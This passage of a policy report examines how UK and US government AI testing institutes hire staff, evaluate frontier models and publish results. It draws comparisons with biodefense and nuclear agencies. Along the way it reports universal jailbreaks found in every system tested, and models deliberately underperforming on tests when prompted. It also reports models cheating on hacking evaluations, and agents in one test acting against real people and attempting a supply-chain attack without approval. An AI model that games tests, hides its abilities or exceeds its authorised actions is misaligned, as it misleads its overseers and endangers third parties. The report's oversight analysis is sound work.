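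British officials need permission to take a new job in more cases. The Business Appointment Rules apply for up to two years after someone leaves, depending on grade. They cover officials who have dealt with a prospective employer or seen its competitors' commercial secrets, which must include many of AISI's testers. The department can impose a waiting period or forbid the person to lobby government. A six-month wait without pay would make a two-year stay much more costly, and strict enforcement could put off the company researchers AISI most wants.

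American ethics rules also restrict people arriving from companies, who should normally stay out of specific matters involving their former employer for their first year unless the agency authorizes them to take part. This is a minor inconvenience for a permanent official, but it covers half of a researcher's two-year appointment, and she may be the person who best understands that company's models. Collin Burns's four days in charge of the American center suggest that having worked for a company can cause political trouble even when the ethics rules do not prevent an appointment.

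These rules barely address what may be the greatest risk from former testers. A tester who joins a company knows how the government looks for dangerous behavior, and her new colleagues could use that knowledge, perhaps unintentionally, to train models that pass the tests without being safer. The same knowledge could help the company find a real weakness before release, so banning such moves would remove this benefit along with the risk. An institute can protect itself better by changing its tests regularly and keeping some secret even from most of its own staff.

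## What staff achieve inside government

Whether an agency makes people safer depends on what its staff find out or decide, and on whether somebody acts on it. Hiring good people, getting them security clearances quickly and keeping them for years is not enough. AISI has published far more results than the American center, so most of the evidence on AI comes from Britain.

### What a government job adds and takes away

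In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos, according to The Star. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 could give American officials a similar advantage. It asks developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them, as the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains. METR, which is outside government, also tested GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released it.

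Classified information is harder to replace. A tester at a nonprofit can measure how well a model advises on handling a pathogen, but she can't know whether a hostile group is trying to get one. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that AISI held exercises and briefings with national security agencies that year to plan for new AI capabilities. AISI's staff can also reach ministers quickly. Burnham read their letter to MPs the day after they dated it.

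Legal authority varies by field. A drug regulator can keep a vaccine off the market until it has inspected the factory, and an NNSA official can refuse to approve a contractor's plan. AISI's testers have no comparable power over an AI company.

In exchange, staff lose some control over their work. A university researcher can usually publish an awkward result, but an official may need permission from the people it embarrasses. Ministers can also drop a subject officials are working on, as Kyle did with bias. Government can be slow too, though AISI worked quickly on Mythos.

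### The Mythos findings

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI published its findings on the model's hacking skills six days later. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test, one of which was a set of separate puzzles where a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos solved 73 percent of the expert-level puzzles, whereas no model had solved any before April 2025.

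The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos failed a second simulation, involving industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first.

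AISI cautioned that its simulated networks had no defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos could attack small, poorly protected networks once it was inside, but AISI could not tell whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. It advised businesses to take ordinary precautions: installing security updates, controlling who has access and keeping good logs.

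Security experts cited the findings widely, according to The Star. Nobody seems to have measured how many businesses then improved their defenses.

The results also went out of date quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* (2026) reported that AISI had cut this estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. A newer version of Mythos has since completed all of AISI's attack simulations, so AISI can no longer use them to tell which of the best models is more dangerous.

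### Safeguards that companies repaired

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests whether people can get around the protections that stop a model from helping with an attack. Its red team typically looks for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many different harmful requests. By December 2025, when it published its first trend report, AISI had found one in every system it had tested. The report drew on two years of work and more than 30 models.

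When the team finds a weakness, it tells the company, which tries to fix it and reports back. Beaumont, then AISI's director, wrote that tests with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities in their protections against biological misuse and had led to fixes. He also cited 62,000 vulnerabilities that AISI and the security company Gray Swan had found in AI agents. The dozens found with OpenAI and Anthropic are better evidence that the testing is useful, because those companies were working with AISI on repairs. The 62,000 figure doesn't show how many of the vulnerabilities mattered or were fixed.

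The trend report compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to break the first system's protections against biological misuse, using a method that was already public. Breaking the second system's protections took more than seven hours and required a new method. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described this kind of change as a huge stride.

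That makes attacks much harder, but the comparison covers only two systems, and part of the difference may be due to their developers. AISI found that simple, widely known attacks still worked on some recent models. More capable models were hardly any better protected than weaker ones (capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in protection). AISI thinks the strength of a model's protections depends mainly on how much effort the company puts into them.

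AISI's share of the credit is hard to work out because companies had also added new training methods and monitoring systems, they employ red teams of their own, and AISI has not published a breakdown. AISI's discovery of a weakness added only a week of better protection if the company would have found it a week later, but much more if the company would have missed it.

### AISI's limits

AISI has no regulatory power, so its testers could not delay a release themselves, even if they found a serious weakness the day before. They could only warn the company and the prime minister. They also do not see how developers train the leading models, so they have to judge a model mostly by its behavior, and it may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

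To study whether models can hide their abilities, AISI asked them to do badly on tests on purpose. Some could, and AISI's methods for catching them were less accurate on a larger model doing a complicated task. The trend report found no case of a model doing this unprompted. Since then, AISI has reported cheating by models in all of its tests of hacking ability, which could make some scores too high. Other scores are probably too low. Mythos, for example, was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on computing.

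Much of the work stays private. For its first two years, AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The trends report does not name the models behind most of its results, so a hospital choosing between two AI systems could not use it to find the safer one. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists informing policy decisions among the report's uses.

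Testing can also create danger. In 2026 AISI disclosed that during a routine hacking test, AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organizations without its approval. It later investigated why one of the models, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). AISI tightened the security of its tests and wrote on 1 October that there was more to do. Anyone assessing AISI's effect on risk should count this incident against it.

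### The American halt on publishing

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed his order, The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that his administration had told the American testing center to pause its public reports on AI models. The pause was to last while officials put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The instruction was separate from the order, which calls for stronger cyber defenses for government networks as well as the new tests, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

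The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reported that the center had published more than 40 evaluations. That seems far too high, since NIST's and AISI's publication lists show five reports on particular models before the halt. The larger figure may include tests whose results went only to companies and officials.

| Published | Model | Developer's country | Tested by |
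|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | United States | US and UK institutes |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | United States | US and UK institutes |
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | China | US center |
| Late 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | China | US center |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | US center |
| *Halt reported, 9 June 2026* | | | |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | China | US center |
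| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | China | US center and AISI |

The center had not published a report devoted to an American model since December 2024, a month before Trump took office, so those reports had already stopped before the halt.

In a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios dated 26 June, Senator Ted Budd argued that publishing CAISI's results helps outside researchers build on its work and warns businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. His office released the letter four days later in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

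Khanna was more critical in his letter to Lutnick of 13 August, which the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP published. He asked why the administration had blocked the center's reports and why the center had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. He also complained that the center no longer published findings on propaganda in Chinese models, although under the president's AI Action Plan it was supposed to study this and publish where appropriate.

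The reports support him on propaganda. In September 2025 NIST announced that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the model's abilities, security and safeguards but has no section on propaganda.

### The security case for secrecy

A detailed evaluation can help an attacker choose a model and learn which of its protections fail. It can also show a rival government how good American models are at hacking. The NSA, which controls the new classified results, can reasonably keep a newly discovered weakness secret until the developer has fixed it.

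This argument justifies withholding some details for some time. AISI publishes scores but withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks, so readers learn that Mythos can take over a weakly defended network but not how it does so.

Security is also a poor explanation for what the center did next. Its GLM-5.2 report also scored American models. On a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, GPT-5.5 41 percent and GLM-5.2 21 percent. The report also compared how often American and Chinese models refused dangerous requests. If the aim was to hide American capabilities or weaknesses, the center should have left these figures out. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so its developer cannot fix the copies people already have. American companies can usually fix a weakness in the models they host before anyone publishes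 it.

Secrecy also has a drawback for the public. In September Trump asked AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact, and by early November his administration had not explained how it would check that they did, ABC News reported. Published tests by a government body would have been one way to check.

### Whether publication has resumed

The center has partly resumed publishing. Its GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July but includes a share value from 17 July, so it must have come out at least five weeks after the halt. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July and updated it on 12 August. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in AISI's simulated attack on a company, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The developer planned to release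 the model for download by 27 July, so the assessment gave defenders a few days' warning.

The center has also kept working on evaluation methods. In October the data company Scale published a chemistry test for AI that it had developed with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments until 22 February on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things.

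But the center does not appear to have published a new evaluation of any model since July, or a report devoted to an American model since 2024. The Associated Press went too far in November when it said the center had "stopped publishing its research", but it was close to right about evaluations.

The rules for the new tests are secret too. The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September. If the pause was meant to last only until the framework was ready, it should have ended in August.

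This gives the center's staff less reason to work there. Officials may still find their tests useful, but outside researchers cannot check or build on them, and a tester who leaves after two years may have little work she can show anyone.

### Results in biodefense

A biodefense agency succeeds if it detects an outbreak sooner, gets a working vaccine to people faster or prevents a pathogen's release. The number of contracts it signs or plans it writes is a much weaker measure of success.

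During the 2022 mpox outbreak, a few officials sped up the arrival of a vaccine. Bavarian Nordic, a Danish company, had produced about 786,000 doses for the United States at a plant that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not yet inspected, so American clinics could not use them. The FDA brought its inspection forward to early July and approved the plant on 27 July. The doses roughly tripled the supply that the government had made available.

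The inspectors clearly made a difference, but the case is weaker evidence about hiring, because the delay depended on where the FDA sent its inspectors as well as on how many it had. American cases peaked in early August and then fell, partly because people at risk changed their behavior, so it is unclear how many infections the extra doses prevented.

A clearer example of the effect of losing staff comes from outside biodefense. In April 2025, CDC turned down Milwaukee's request for help with lead in its schools because the agency had just dismissed its lead poisoning team. Losing a team that investigates outbreaks could likewise lead CDC to refuse help during an epidemic, though this is an inference.

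### Results in nuclear security

NNSA's best-documented example is the failure of a capacitor for two modernized warheads, the B61-12 and the W88 Alt 370. NNSA told Congress in 2019 that replacing it would cost as much as $850 million and delay the warheads by about a year and a half. An internal review in 2020 blamed the failure partly on a shortage of federal staff. More officials with the time to question the contractor's choice of capacitor might have prevented this.

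Still, the warhead was late and expensive. Whether the delay made anyone less safe depends on whether newer weapons deter war, which is disputed. NNSA also cut back its oversight of nuclear material after its recent staff losses. This is more clearly bad for safety, since faults are more likely to go unnoticed with fewer checks. No public evidence links the cutback to a theft or an accident.

Removing weapons material comes closest to reducing risk directly. Once NNSA has taken highly enriched uranium out of a civilian reactor, nobody can steal it from there. But the total weight removed doesn't measure how much the risk has fallen, because a few kilograms at a badly guarded site may pose a greater risk than a ton at a secure one.

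### From reports to lower risk

Tests and reports lower risk only if they lead someone to change a model, a vaccine order or a guard post, and that change prevents harm. AISI has good evidence that it finds weaknesses and some evidence that companies fix them, but little evidence that the fixes have stopped an attack.

Breaking a safeguard does not show that the model's answer is dangerous. AISI warns that the information may be wrong or too hard for a novice to follow. Its uplift studies test more directly whether AI helps novices. In one, people without scientific training who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure, compared with people who had only the internet. If one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, that would mean about one in three of the AI group. Even with a workable procedure, a person would still need materials, equipment and practice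 to make a weapon.

A repair to a closed model may also delay misuse by only a few months, unless defenders use that time well. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. People can easily strip the safeguards from an open-weight model.

The main difficulty in judging what staff achieve is that the disasters these agencies try to prevent are rare. If a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and an excellent agency halves it, the chance of getting through 20 years without one rises from about 82 to 90 percent. Twenty quiet years would be nearly as likely without the agency, so they are almost no evidence of whether its staff did any good. This is true for AI, epidemics and nuclear weapons, however long an agency has existed.

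Agencies can still collect better evidence on the earlier steps. AISI could publish how many of the weaknesses it reported were new to the company, how long each took to repair and whether the repair passed a second test. The FDA could track how long finished vaccines wait for an inspector, and NNSA could record how often its officials stop a bad technical decision before it becomes expensive. These figures would show whether an agency's work changes decisions or mainly produces reports, though they would not prove that the world is safer.
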